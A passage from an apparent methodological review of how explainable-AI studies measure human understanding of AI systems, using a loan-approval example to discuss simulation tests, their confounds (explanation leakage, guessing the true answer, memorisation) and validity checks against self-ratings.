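- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risks.

Epistemic access includes understanding the AI system, knowing which interventions are available, and knowing what they would do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the same four conditions and stresses that overseers need sustained motivation as well as understanding and control. A loan officer who understands the gap rule might still let Ana's rejection stand because the bank requires officers to write a report each time they override the system.

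Oversight performance also depends on authority, time and incentives, so even a perfect test of understanding would not correlate perfectly with it. Researchers who want to know how much understanding contributes could keep these factors the same for all participants.

### Understanding as a set of abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe understanding in terms of what a person can do. They prefer abilities to mental representations partly because researchers can test abilities. They sort them into six clusters, which for the loan system might look like this:

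- **Recognizing:** the officer knows that a long purple bar means a feature counted toward rejection.
- **Assessing:** she can judge whether the rejection, or the system as a whole, is adequate.
- **Predicting:** she can anticipate what the system will decide about the next applicant.
- **Intervening:** she can change the inputs or the system to get a result she wants.
- **Explaining:** she can say what caused the rejection, or how the system's parts produce its decisions.
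- **Designing:** she can specify the components of a loan system that would meet the bank's requirements.

The clusters form a pyramid, from recognizing, usually the easiest, to designing. But a person can have a higher ability without the lower ones. Someone who knows nothing about lending may be able to explain how the system reached a decision but not judge whether the decision was appropriate.

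Speith and colleagues explicitly distinguish predicting an output from noticing that it is inadequate and from intervening. People can notice that an output is inadequate without having been able to predict it. They can learn to predict just by watching inputs and outputs, but intervening typically requires knowing which variables to change. It also requires reasoning backward from the desired result to the change that would produce it.

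Which abilities matter depends on who needs to understand the system and why. If an AI system ranks job applicants, for example, a rejected applicant has to assess whether her rejection was fair. An outside auditor has to assess the system's statistics and predict whether it will keep treating groups fairly. A developer has to intervene if the system is unfair.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that researchers should skip this debate and aim directly at goals such as fairness. On this view, the bank should count how many wrongful rejections its officers catch, without worrying about what they understand. Speith and colleagues reply that a separate account of understanding shows what different goals have in common and how explanations contribute to them. It could also help the bank learn why an explanation failed. If officers caught no more errors with a new chart, tests of separate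 abilities could show whether they had misread it, or had read it correctly but not known that a gap is a poor reason to refuse a loan.

### Knowing that and knowing how

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding into comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". Each can be shallow or deep. In one example, a short computer program prints the song "99 Bottles". Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the lyrics, while someone with deep comprehension might notice that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. Someone with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammatical error takes deep enabledness.

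Buschmeier and colleagues discuss a bank's website where a client can change the details of a loan request and ask why the outcome differs. As the client experiments, she gets better at predicting how a change will affect the decision, which they count as enabledness, or knowing how to do something. By this account, a high simulation score is evidence that a person knows how to predict the system's decisions. It is weaker evidence of comprehension, because people can predict well and still state the wrong rule.

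Buschmeier and colleagues suggest combining a task with questions about it. If a person succeeds at the task but can't say how or why, her comprehension is probably shallow. They recognize that practice can make knowledge harder to put into words, as with native English speakers who use "I am reading" correctly but couldn't state the rule. An experienced officer might likewise sense that a rejection is wrong but be unable to say why. She could still overturn it, but would have trouble telling a developer what to fix.

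### The memorizer

A stronger claim is that whoever can predict a system understands it. Colin, Fel and colleagues come close to this claim in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), where they write that people understand a model's rules "if we can use those inferred rules to correctly predict its output". They tested explanations of image classifiers with 1,150 online participants. Most participants studied images with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps meant to show which parts of each image mattered, then predicted the outputs for new images without heatmaps.

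One classifier used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. In the third session, people who had studied heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84.1 percent of its outputs, compared with 62.9 percent for people without explanations. This gain probably reflects real learning about the classifier. But unlike loan officers who learn the gap rule, participants who learned this rule needed no special knowledge to see that it was faulty, because snow is obviously a bad reason to call a dog a wolf.

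Grad-CAM did much worse on a set of images that the researchers chose for studying failures. The classifier got half of these images wrong. None of the six explanation methods improved overall accuracy on the set, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score. An explanation that exposes one simple shortcut may be little help with more varied mistakes.

A person who predicts perfectly from memory poses a problem for the claim. Suppose the loan system uses 20 income bands, 20 debt bands and 25 possible gaps, from 0 to 24 months. Hugo has memorized the decision for all 10,000 combinations. He scores 1.00 on any forward simulation test, even one that uses unfamiliar applications. He does equally well on counterfactual simulation, because he can recall the decision for a changed application as easily as for the original.

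Hugo doesn't know which of those decisions are wrong, because the table has no column for whether the applicant would repay. He also doesn't know how to correct them. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), a paper about models in biology, points out that different mechanisms can produce the same output. A programmer might have written the gap rule by hand, or the system might have learned it from old records. Hugo's table would be the same either way, but the bank would have to delete a line of code in the first case and retrain the system in the second. After either correction, much of what he memorized would be out of date.

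Speith and colleagues discuss a similar objection about people who predict well by luck. They answer that lucky guessing is not really predicting, and that researchers can detect it by asking about a range of counterfactual cases. Such questions would expose a guesser, or someone who had memorized only a study's examples, but they would not expose Hugo.

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) argue more generally that a person can reproduce a process without understanding it. They cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces sensible Chinese answers. They also distinguish functional mental models from structural ones. A person with a functional model of a lamp knows that flipping the switch turns it on, while a person with a structural model knows about the circuit and so has a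 better chance of finding the problem when the lamp stays dark.

Hugo could work out the gap rule from his table by comparing rows that differ only in the gap and seeing where the decision changes. That would take more than remembering, and a forward simulation test wouldn't show whether he had done it. Memorizing more, such as the right decision for each applicant and the best correction for each fault, would make him a more useful overseer, but only tests of assessing and intervening would reveal the improvement.

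With a realistic system, no real person could do what Hugo does, because even ten inputs with ten values each would produce ten billion rows. But people can memorize the cases in a small study, which is a problem when the test cases closely resemble the ones they memorized.

### The engineer

The title of Colin and colleagues' paper states the converse claim, that a person who can't predict a system doesn't understand it. Ines, who built another version of the loan system, is a difficult case for this claim. Her version is a neural network with two million weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. She knows how the network turns an application into a decision, and that its training records come from years when the bank's staff routinely turned away people with employment gaps. But each decision takes about two million multiplications, which would take her 23 days by hand at one per second.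 On a test full of borderline applications, she would mostly have to guess.

Ines still understands much that Hugo doesn't. She can explain where the gap rule came from and recommend better training records. She can also predict where the system will fail without predicting any single decision. If the records include very few applicants from abroad, she can warn the bank that decisions about them will be unreliable, although she can't say which ones will be wrong.

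With a computer, Ines could run the network and get every output right, but so could anyone else who knew how to run it. Her score would not measure her knowledge of the network.

However, Ines might not be a good overseer. Buschmeier and colleagues use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that a person has but fails to apply when needed. Ines may know all about the old records but not think of them when Ana's file appears. She may also know too little about lending to assess the decision.

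Someone who understands part of a system should still be able to predict something about the cases that part affects. If Ines understands the gap rule, she should expect the system to favor the applicant with the shorter gap when two applications are otherwise identical. This gives some support to Baer and colleagues' view of prediction as a minimal requirement. But a low score counts against her only if the test includes cases the gap rule affects and doesn't depend on lengthy calculation.

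The minimal requirement is less convincing for some oversight tasks and some explanations. An officer experienced enough to overturn Ana's rejection at a glance does not need to predict the system's next decision. An explanation can also help an officer without improving her predictions. Suppose the explanation shows the most similar applications in the training data, and none of them is much like Ana's. The officer now has a good reason to distrust the decision and review the case herself. But she is no better at predicting what the system would decide about such a person, so a forward simulation test would show no benefit.

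### Which abilities forward simulation tests

Forward simulation tests predicting. It also tests part of recognizing, because participants have to read the outputs and any explanations. It doesn't test assessing, which all five oversight tasks require. If researchers interpret the score as a measure of the understanding an overseer needs, this is a clear case of construct underrepresentation. The score might still predict oversight performance if people who predict well also tend to assess and intervene well, but researchers would have to show that they do.

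Other simulation tasks fill only some of the gaps. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked participants to intervene by changing an input until the AI's output flipped. In Ana's case, that would mean changing her application, a skill she needs more than her officer does. The officer has to choose a change to the system and then predict how the changed system will behave.

The table below applies Speith and colleagues' definitions to the loan system, and a different system might need other entries. The table omits designing because none of the five tasks requires the officer to build a system.

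| Oversight task | Recognizing | Assessing | Predicting | Intervening | Explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one output | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful |
| Noticing a pattern of faults | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful |
| Predicting where the system will fail | Needed | Needed | Needed for particular cases | Not needed | Helpful |
| Choosing a correction | Needed | Needed | Needed for the corrected system | Needed | Needed |
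| Stopping the system | Needed | Needed | Helpful | Needed | Not needed |
| **Does forward simulation test this ability?** | **Partly** | **No** | **Yes, for the current system** | **No** | **No** |

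## How people can score well without understanding the system

Forward simulation, in which people predict an AI system's output, tests only part of what an overseer needs to know. Even for that part, scores can be too high because people can score well without knowing how the system behaves. They can read the output off the explanation, recognize an item they have already seen, give the correct answer to the task, or skip items that look hard. These are all examples of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

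### Explanations that give away the output

A volunteer might be asked to predict the decision on Ana's application while looking at the bar chart that explains it. The purple bars, which count toward rejection, add up to more than the green ones, so he correctly predicts a rejection. He could have done this without being able to read the labels on the bars.

Written explanations leak the output just as easily. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the AI's explanation says such runners are "likely to be exhausted". The researchers had a language model guess answers from explanations alone. They estimated that human-written explanations give away the answer about 85 percent of the time in one set of commonsense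 questions and about 97 percent of the time in a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another.

Hase and colleagues do not regard a leaking explanation as a bad one. An overseer can already see the output, so an explanation that restates it does her no harm. It does distort a prediction test, and they proposed an adjusted score to correct for this:

*A* = (*D*₁ + *D*₀)/2

*D*₁ is the average gain in accuracy from explanations that leak the output, and *D*₀ is the average gain from the rest. The adjusted score is the mean of the two. Suppose 85 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 15 lower it by 10. The plain average is a gain of 15.5 points, but the adjusted score is only 5. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage may overwhelm this adjustment. If 97 of 100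 explanations leaked, the other three would determine half of the score.

A simpler control is to remove the explanations before the test. *ConSim* (2025), a procedure for simulation tests with people or language models, does this because an explanation at that stage "would leak the label". Baer and colleagues could leave their explanation on the screen because it did not reveal the answer. The shading showed where the important feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, and its position was unrelated to the class.

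Comparing scores with and without explanations does not always show whether participants understand the system. Researchers sometimes also replace class names with labels such as "Class 0" so that participants can't work out the right answer on their own. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* used such labels in a test taken by language models. An "explanation" that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" scored higher than every genuine explanation method, even though it contained no information about how the AI decided who was a surgeon.

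### Items that participants have already seen

If some of the 20 test applications also appeared in the practice round, a volunteer can get them right from memory. Researchers can easily remove exact repeats, but near repeats are harder to spot. A volunteer who remembers that the system rejected a 30-year-old applicant may predict rejection for a 31-year-old with an almost identical file, without knowing whether age, debt or an employment gap caused the rejection.

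Counterfactual simulation is especially open to the strategy of predicting that the output will stay the same, because participants see the original output just before predicting the new one. In Hong and Roth's study, the follow-up question was sometimes almost a paraphrase of the original, and many participants predicted that the robot would repeat its answer. Without explanations, participants were right 82 percent of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 percent of the time when it overturned an assumption behind the original question. Part of that difference may come from how often the robot repeated its answer in each case. Hase and Bansal made the strategy useless by choosing changed inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time.

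### Guessing the true answer

Participants can also ignore the AI and answer the question themselves. Most AI systems in use are usually right, so participants who usually answer correctly will usually give the same answer as the AI.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, the AI and the participant are each right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the items. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, and they give the same answer there too because each item has only one wrong answer. They therefore agree on 82 percent of the items, so a participant who used their own answers as predictions of the AI's would get a simulation score of .82 without knowing anything about the AI.

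These scores are even higher when the participants and the AI system are more accurate. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, uses the same formula to calculate that two independent observers who are each right 95 percent of the time agree on 90.5 percent of items.

When the AI is wrong, the participant matches its output only if she is wrong too, which happens 10 percent of the time. These errors are the outputs an overseer most needs to anticipate, but they hardly affect the participant's total score because a random set of 20 items contains only two on average.

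Researchers can balance the test by choosing items so that the AI is right on half of them. The participant's score then falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent.

| Items | Share the participant matches | Weight in an ordinary test | Weight in a balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| AI is wrong | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **All items** | | **Score: 82%** | **Score: 50%** |

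Balancing gives the AI's errors more weight but doesn't change how well the participant predicts them. Her balanced score would be 50 percent however good she was at the task, because knowing more of the true answers would add matches on the AI's correct outputs and remove equally many on its errors.

Researchers also need to balance the outputs. Suppose a test of the loan system has ten faulty decisions, all rejections, and ten sound ones, five of them rejections. A volunteer who always predicted rejection would score .75. Hase and Bansal prevented this by using equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

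The calculation assumes independent mistakes, but people and AI systems often find the same items hard. For example, both might misread a sarcastic film review. Suppose the participant is still right on 90 percent of all items but on only 60 percent of those the AI gets wrong. She would then match 40 percent of the AI's errors and about 93 percent of its correct outputs. Without knowing anything about the AI, she would score .88 on an ordinary test and .67 on a balanced one.

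Hase and Bansal's participants did better than chance on balanced items before they saw any explanations, averaging 62.67 percent on film reviews and 70.74 percent on data about people's incomes. This may be partly because people make some of the same mistakes as the AI. The participants had already seen examples of the AI's outputs, so some of this could be real learning. But in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models given no examples or explanations scored above .70 on several balanced datasets. Always giving the true answer would score only .50, so the language models must have matched at least 40 percent of the AI's errors. A balanced test therefore still needs a comparison score from people who have not seen explanations.

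Another way to keep people from predicting a model's output by guessing the correct answer is to choose a task they can't do well. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked participants to predict whether a model would classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can tell the difference only about 60 percent of the time, while BERT, an early language model, was right 89.8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent of BERT's, people who guessed the correct answer would match the model on about 58 percent of reviews. Participants without explanations matched it on 57.1 percent, even though they had practiced on 20 reviews and could edit them to see how the output changed. Explanations did not clearly improve prediction. A low baseline makes any real gain easier to interpret, but these participants couldn't do the task well themselves, unlike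 an experienced loan officer judging applications.

### What balancing costs in realism

Hase and Bansal's models were right 81 to 83 percent of the time on ordinary data, but the test examples were balanced so that the models were right on only half of them. The researchers used a screening test to check that participants understood this. Someone who knows that half the outputs are wrong has good reason to look for a mistake in each one. A loan officer whose system is right nine times out of ten has much less reason to, and may pay less attention.

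The bank also can't tell from the overall score on a balanced test how often its officers would predict the system correctly at work. The more reliable a system is, the harder it is to find enough faults to test people on. If the loan system erred on 1 percent of applications, researchers would need to check about 1,000 applications to find ten faults. If the bank's records of who repaid were also wrong 1 percent of the time, about half of the apparent faults would be mistakes in the records.

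### Skipping hard items

People can also raise their scores by predicting only when they are sure, if skipped items don't count. Suppose one volunteer learns that the system rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year. Eight of the 20 test applicants have such a gap. He predicts those eight correctly and skips the rest, for a score of 1.00. Another volunteer studies bar charts, answers every item and gets 16 right, for a score of .80. If the first volunteer had to flip a coin for the 12 items he skipped, he would average .70.

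Hase and Bansal required people to answer every item so that the results would not favor explanations that cover only a few cases. But overseers benefit from knowing when they can't predict a system. Researchers can account for this by letting people skip items and reporting both how many they answered and how many they got right. Hong and Roth did this for the language models they used as judges.

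### Hase and Bansal's experiment

Hase and Bansal ran the first study to combine four controls. They separated explained cases from test cases, measured how well people predicted the model's output without explanations, balanced the items between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong, and required a prediction for every item. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an explanation for the original input but not for the changed version, and had to predict the model's output on the changed version.

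The researchers tested 32 undergraduates in person. They excluded two students who did poorly on the screening test and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten students took a second test with different data and a different explanation method. The final dataset had 39 tests and 2,166 responses, 1,103 from forward simulation and 1,063 from counterfactual simulation.

Half of the study used text, in the form of short film reviews that a model classed as positive or negative. The other half used tabular data, meaning rows of facts about people, from which a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw one of five kinds of explanation:

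- **LIME** gave a weight to each of the most important features.
- **Anchor** gave an if-then rule that predicted the output with high confidence.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar known case and the features that made it similar.
- **Decision Boundary** showed a series of small edits that would change the output.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations, with the margin of the 95 percent confidence interval. Each response counts twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

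| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

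Only two of the 20 intervals exclude zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points, with an interval from 2.42 to 20.08. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, with an interval from 0.98 to 18.08. Either effect could be large or barely noticeable. Even if none of the explanations worked, on average one of 20 comparisons would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so both results need replication.

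The other 18 results are inconclusive, so they don't show that the explanations failed. For Decision Boundary explanations of text, the interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 11. Such intervals are wide partly because the researchers divided a small group of students among ten combinations of data and explanation, some of which had only a few complete tests. They are also wide because everyone working with the same type of data saw the same items. This made the comparison between explanations fairer, but each additional test provided less new information.

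Confidence intervals generally shrink with the square root of the amount of data. For the interval around the 3.80-point gain from Composite explanations of text to exclude zero, the study would have needed about eight and a half times as much data, with more items as well as more people. The controls made the scores easier to interpret, but they could not make up for a small sample or rule out that people improved because they were answering the same items a second time.

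### Which controls recent studies use

Researchers have adopted these controls unevenly. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified texts without explanations, then predicted each model output after seeing an explanation of that same output, which could reveal the answer. The researchers also chose items on which the models were right 80 to 90 percent of the time, so a participant who knew the true answers and ignored the explanations would have scored 80 to 90 percent.

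Hong and Roth took more precautions, measuring accuracy without explanations first and asking for a guess on every item, but they do not report balancing the items by whether the robot was right. Although they told people to predict the robot's answer, people may still have used their own answer as their best guess, since the robot was usually right.

Baer and colleagues' participants got new test items, with equal numbers of each class, and had no prior knowledge from which to guess the truth. The results suggest that these precautions worked, because participants averaged .525, close to chance, when the shading was least accurate. But the simulated AI was right by definition, so the researchers couldn't balance items by its correctness or test whether people could predict its errors. They also had no group without explanations, since they were comparing more accurate explanations with less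 accurate ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant judged whether each of eight AI answers was correct. Four were correct and four were incorrect, so someone who trusted every answer would have been right half the time. This task is closer to an overseer's work than forward simulation is, but it tests whether people can assess outputs rather than predict them.

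### Reporting scores for correct and faulty outputs

Studies of prediction should report simulation scores separately for items the AI got right and items it got wrong. In the invented results below, two explanations of a loan system have the same overall score when the system is right 90 percent of the time, but one helps people predict the system's errors much better than the other.

| Explanation | Score on correct outputs | Score on faulty outputs | Overall, system 90% right | Overall, balanced test |
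|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar charts | .93 | .13 | .85 | .53 |
| Similar applications | .87 | .67 | .85 | .77 |

With the two separate scores, a reader can calculate the overall score for any level of accuracy:

*S* = *a* × *S*correct + (1 − *a*) × *S*faulty

Here *a* is the share of outputs that are right. If the system were right 99 percent of the time, bar charts would score higher overall, .92 to .87, though they would be just as poor at helping people predict faults. If it were right 80 percent of the time, similar applications would score higher, .83 to .77. The formula assumes that people predict equally well however common faults are. Researchers could check this assumption by giving some participants a test with a realistic share of faults.

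Researchers should also report the number of faulty items and a confidence interval for each score. One person's score on two faulty items is almost uninformative. Even with ten, the standard error is about .16 if the true score is .50. Including extra faulty items, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends, makes the estimate more precise without requiring hundreds of items.

Both scores need to be compared with those of people who have not seen explanations and those from simple strategies, such as always giving the true answer, the most common output or the previous output. In an early study, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict whether an AI would correctly answer questions about pictures. Participants with no practice were right 62.66 percent of the time, but always predicting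 success would have given them 58.29 percent. Participants who received feedback during practice did 13.09 points better than those who didn't, while explanations made no significant difference.

Researchers who want a single figure can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent guessers with the same accuracies would agree. For the participant who agreed with the AI on 82 percent of items by guessing the truth, expected agreement is also 82 percent, so kappa is zero. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) applied this correction to comparisons between people and image classifiers. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) recommend using equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses from the reference party. Kappa can then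 be read as the share of responses that the other party copied. If the AI is the reference, a score of .70 on a balanced two-way test gives a kappa of .40.

Kappa requires a lot of data. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, its confidence interval was still about .2 wide with 400 trials, so kappa is of little use for judging one volunteer on 20 items. It also doesn't separate knowledge of the AI from a tendency to make the same mistakes as the AI. The participant who scored .88 because she and the AI found the same items hard would have a kappa of .33, although she knew nothing about the AI.

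## Whether different measures of understanding agree

Even when a simulation test is well controlled, it can be unclear what its scores measure. A volunteer who predicts the loan system's errors better than any simple strategy has learned something, but it may not be something an overseer could use. Researchers can gather more evidence by measuring the same person's understanding in other ways, such as asking her to state the system's rule or rate how well she understands it. Some researchers have started giving prediction tests to computer programs instead of people, and the programs' scores are useful only if they agree with human scores.

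### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Two measures of the same construct should agree. Psychologists call this convergent evidence. They also look for discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different constructs agree less. If a test of understanding correlated .50 with another test of understanding but .80 with a test of reading speed, it would probably be measuring reading speed.

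In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske showed how to check for both kinds of evidence at once. They were concerned that scores on two questionnaires can correlate just because both are questionnaires, since some people agree with almost any statement. They advised measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" was their word for a construct).

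The matrix below uses invented data. Volunteers rate their understanding of the loan system and their trust in it. They also take a forward simulation test, which measures understanding, and review a batch of decisions. The share of decisions they accept without opening the file measures trust. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Understanding, rated | Trust, rated | Understanding, task | Trust, task |
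|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Understanding, rated** | (.90) | | | |
| **Trust, rated** | .60 | (.90) | | |
| **Understanding, task** | .20 | .05 | (.70) | |
| **Trust, task** | .10 | .35 | .15 | (.70) |

Rated understanding correlates .20 with the simulation score, and the two measures of trust correlate .35. Both correlations meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements that they be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods, which are .05 and .10. They should also be higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, but rated understanding correlates .60 with rated trust. If this were because understanding and trust really go together, the two tasks should also correlate strongly, and they correlate only .15. The ratings probably have more to do with how people answer questionnaires, or with a general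 liking for the system, than with what they know about it.

Measurement error lowers correlations, so researchers should check whether it could explain a low one. The highest expected correlation between two measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For rated understanding and the simulation score, this is √(.90 × .70), or .79. Dividing the observed correlation of .20 by .79 gives an estimated correlation of .25 between error-free versions of the two measures, so measurement error explains very little of the disagreement.

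Low agreement between two measures doesn't show that either is flawed. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Speith and colleagues argue, a person may be better at predicting a system than at explaining it, and good tests of those two abilities would correlate only moderately.

### Predicting the AI and stating its rule

Baer and colleagues' experiment with shaded curves allows an unusually clear comparison, because the researchers wrote the AI's rule themselves and could tell whether a participant had stated it correctly. They divided their 200 participants into four groups that differed in how accurately the shading marked the peak or valley that decided the AI's answer. At 100 percent correctness, the shading was centered on the right stretch of the curve. At 85 percent, the researchers moved it sideways so that 15 percent of it covered an irrelevant stretch beside the right one.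 The other two groups had 70 and 55 percent correctness. The shading looked the same in every group, and participants could not check its correctness.

After the 20 test curves, participants described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI used. Two coders counted a description as right if it mentioned local peaks or valleys, and as wrong if it named something else, such as the overall trend or the position of the shading. The last category covers people who found no pattern or described only the shading.

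| Correctness of shading | People | Mean simulation score | Standard deviation | Right rule | Wrong rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Simulation scores fell as the shading became less correct, but not steadily. Scores were .146 lower at 70 percent correctness than at 100 percent (95 percent confidence interval .070 to .222). Reducing correctness from 70 to 55 percent made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of .10, or two more errors in 20. They could not determine whether scores were lower at 85 percent than at 100 percent, because the estimated loss was .066 but the interval ran from a loss of .148 to a gain of .017.

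Some participants worked out how to predict the AI and others did not, which the averages do not show. With fully correct shading, 23 of the 51 participants scored at least .80, while many of the others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 percent correctness, nobody scored above .75. Worse shading mostly reduced the number of people who succeeded, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate. An average of .690 therefore describes few people in the group, and a bank would be wrong to treat it as the typical officer's level of understanding.

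Prediction and rule-stating scores give fairly similar rankings of the explanations. On both measures, explanations that were 100 or 85 percent correct scored well above those that were 70 or 55 percent correct. The order of the top two differs between the measures, but neither shows a clear difference between them. This is encouraging for claims about explanation methods, although the evidence is limited to four versions of one kind of shading.

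The measures agree less well about individuals. Of the 23 people who scored at least .80 with fully correct shading, 12 stated the right rule, 9 stated a wrong one and 2 stated none. Of the 28 who scored lower, only 2 stated the right rule. Treating each measure as pass or fail gives a correlation of .50. Most people who stated the right rule could also predict the AI, but almost half of the good predictors didn't state it.

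Luck can't explain the high scores of those 11 people, so they had learned something that worked. Someone who guessed on every curve would get 16 or more of the 20 right about six times in a thousand, so a group of 51 guessers would usually contain no such score.

Participants may have understood the AI only partly, learning to connect the look of the shaded stretch with a class without working out what the AI responded to. A rough rule such as "the shaded part is high" would sort many peaks from valleys. Baer and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned to use the explanation without forming an accurate picture of the AI. Such people would do well while the explanations were accurate, but might not notice if they became inaccurate.

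Others may have known the rule but been unable to express it. Abstract curves are hard to describe, and participants could answer only in a text box. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking people to choose the rule from a list or to sketch a curve that the AI would put in Class A. A person who drew a sharp peak would show that she knew what mattered, even if her written answer did not.

Coding mistakes probably explain a smaller share. The two coders at first agreed on 173 of the 200 descriptions (kappa = .745) and settled the rest by discussion. If they disagreed at the same 13.5 percent rate on the 23 good predictors, about three descriptions would be affected, far fewer than 11. However, both coders followed the same guidelines, so they could have made the same mistakes without disagreeing. Some of those mistakes would have overstated people's understanding, since a passing mention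 of "peaks" could count as the right rule.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a few extra test items could. Suppose a participant writes that the AI puts rising curves in Class A. The researchers could show her a falling curve with a shaded peak. If she predicts Class A, she is using the peak but described her reasoning badly. If she predicts Class B, she believes the rule she wrote, and her high score came from curves on which her rule and the correct one gave the same answer.

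A bank officer could predict rejections well but believe that debt caused them when the real cause was employment gaps. The officer would then report the wrong fault, and the developers would change how the system treats debt while it kept rejecting people with employment gaps. A bank that needs officers to report faults should test both whether they can predict a decision and whether they can identify its cause.

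### What people say about their own understanding

Asking people whether they understand an AI system takes a minute and requires no test items. Baer and colleagues asked participants to rate five statements about the explanations, adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale. The ratings correlated between .65 and .83 with each other but at most .24 with simulation scores. This resembles the failure in the invented matrix, because the ratings' close agreement with each other is not evidence that they measure the understanding people showed on the simulation test.

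Those figures are averages over the four groups. When the shading was fully correct, ratings correlated with simulation scores at between .28 and .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. The researchers conclude that ratings were related to accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If so, ratings would be least useful when explanations contain errors, which is when a bank most needs a warning.

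That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the simulation scores in the weaker groups contain little except luck. Kuder–Richardson formula 21 estimates a test's reliability from its number of items *n*, its mean *m* and its standard deviation *s*:

*ρ* = (*n*/(*n* − 1)) × (1 − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*ns*²))

It gives a reliability of .85 for the group with fully correct shading, .67 for the group with 85 percent correctness, .29 for the group with 70 percent, and .21 for the remaining group. When hardly anyone has learned to predict the AI, scores differ mostly because of lucky and unlucky guesses, which no questionnaire could predict. Even if a single rating had a reliability of .80, a true correlation of .40 would appear as about .19 in the group with 70 percent correctness. With about 50 people per group, each correlation is also uncertain by nearly .3 in either direction.

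Many participants thought they understood an AI that they could not predict, a result that doesn't depend on these correlations. With fully correct shading, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70 percent correctness, 40 percent still agreed, and with 55 percent correctness, 37 percent did, although nobody in those two groups scored above .75 and most scored near chance.

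People can also give useful and empty explanations similar ratings. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. During practice, one group received no explanations. Another received explanations with real content, for example that someone with a long life ahead should wait because monthly payments will be larger. A third received empty explanations, in which they were told little more than that the best age would bring in the most money.

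On the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had received empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had received none. Yet the two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This shows that people can be just as pleased with an explanation that teaches them nothing. However, the test measured knowledge of pensions rather than of an AI system, so it is only indirect evidence about AI explanations.

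Some ratings in this study did correlate with performance. People who thought the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors (a correlation of −.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped (−.32). But participants saw their error after every test answer and gave their ratings at the end, so they may have been reporting how the test had gone. An officer who never learns which of her decisions were wrong can't base her ratings on such feedback, and neither could the participants in the experiment with the curves, who got none during the test.

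### Questionnaires built by psychometric methods

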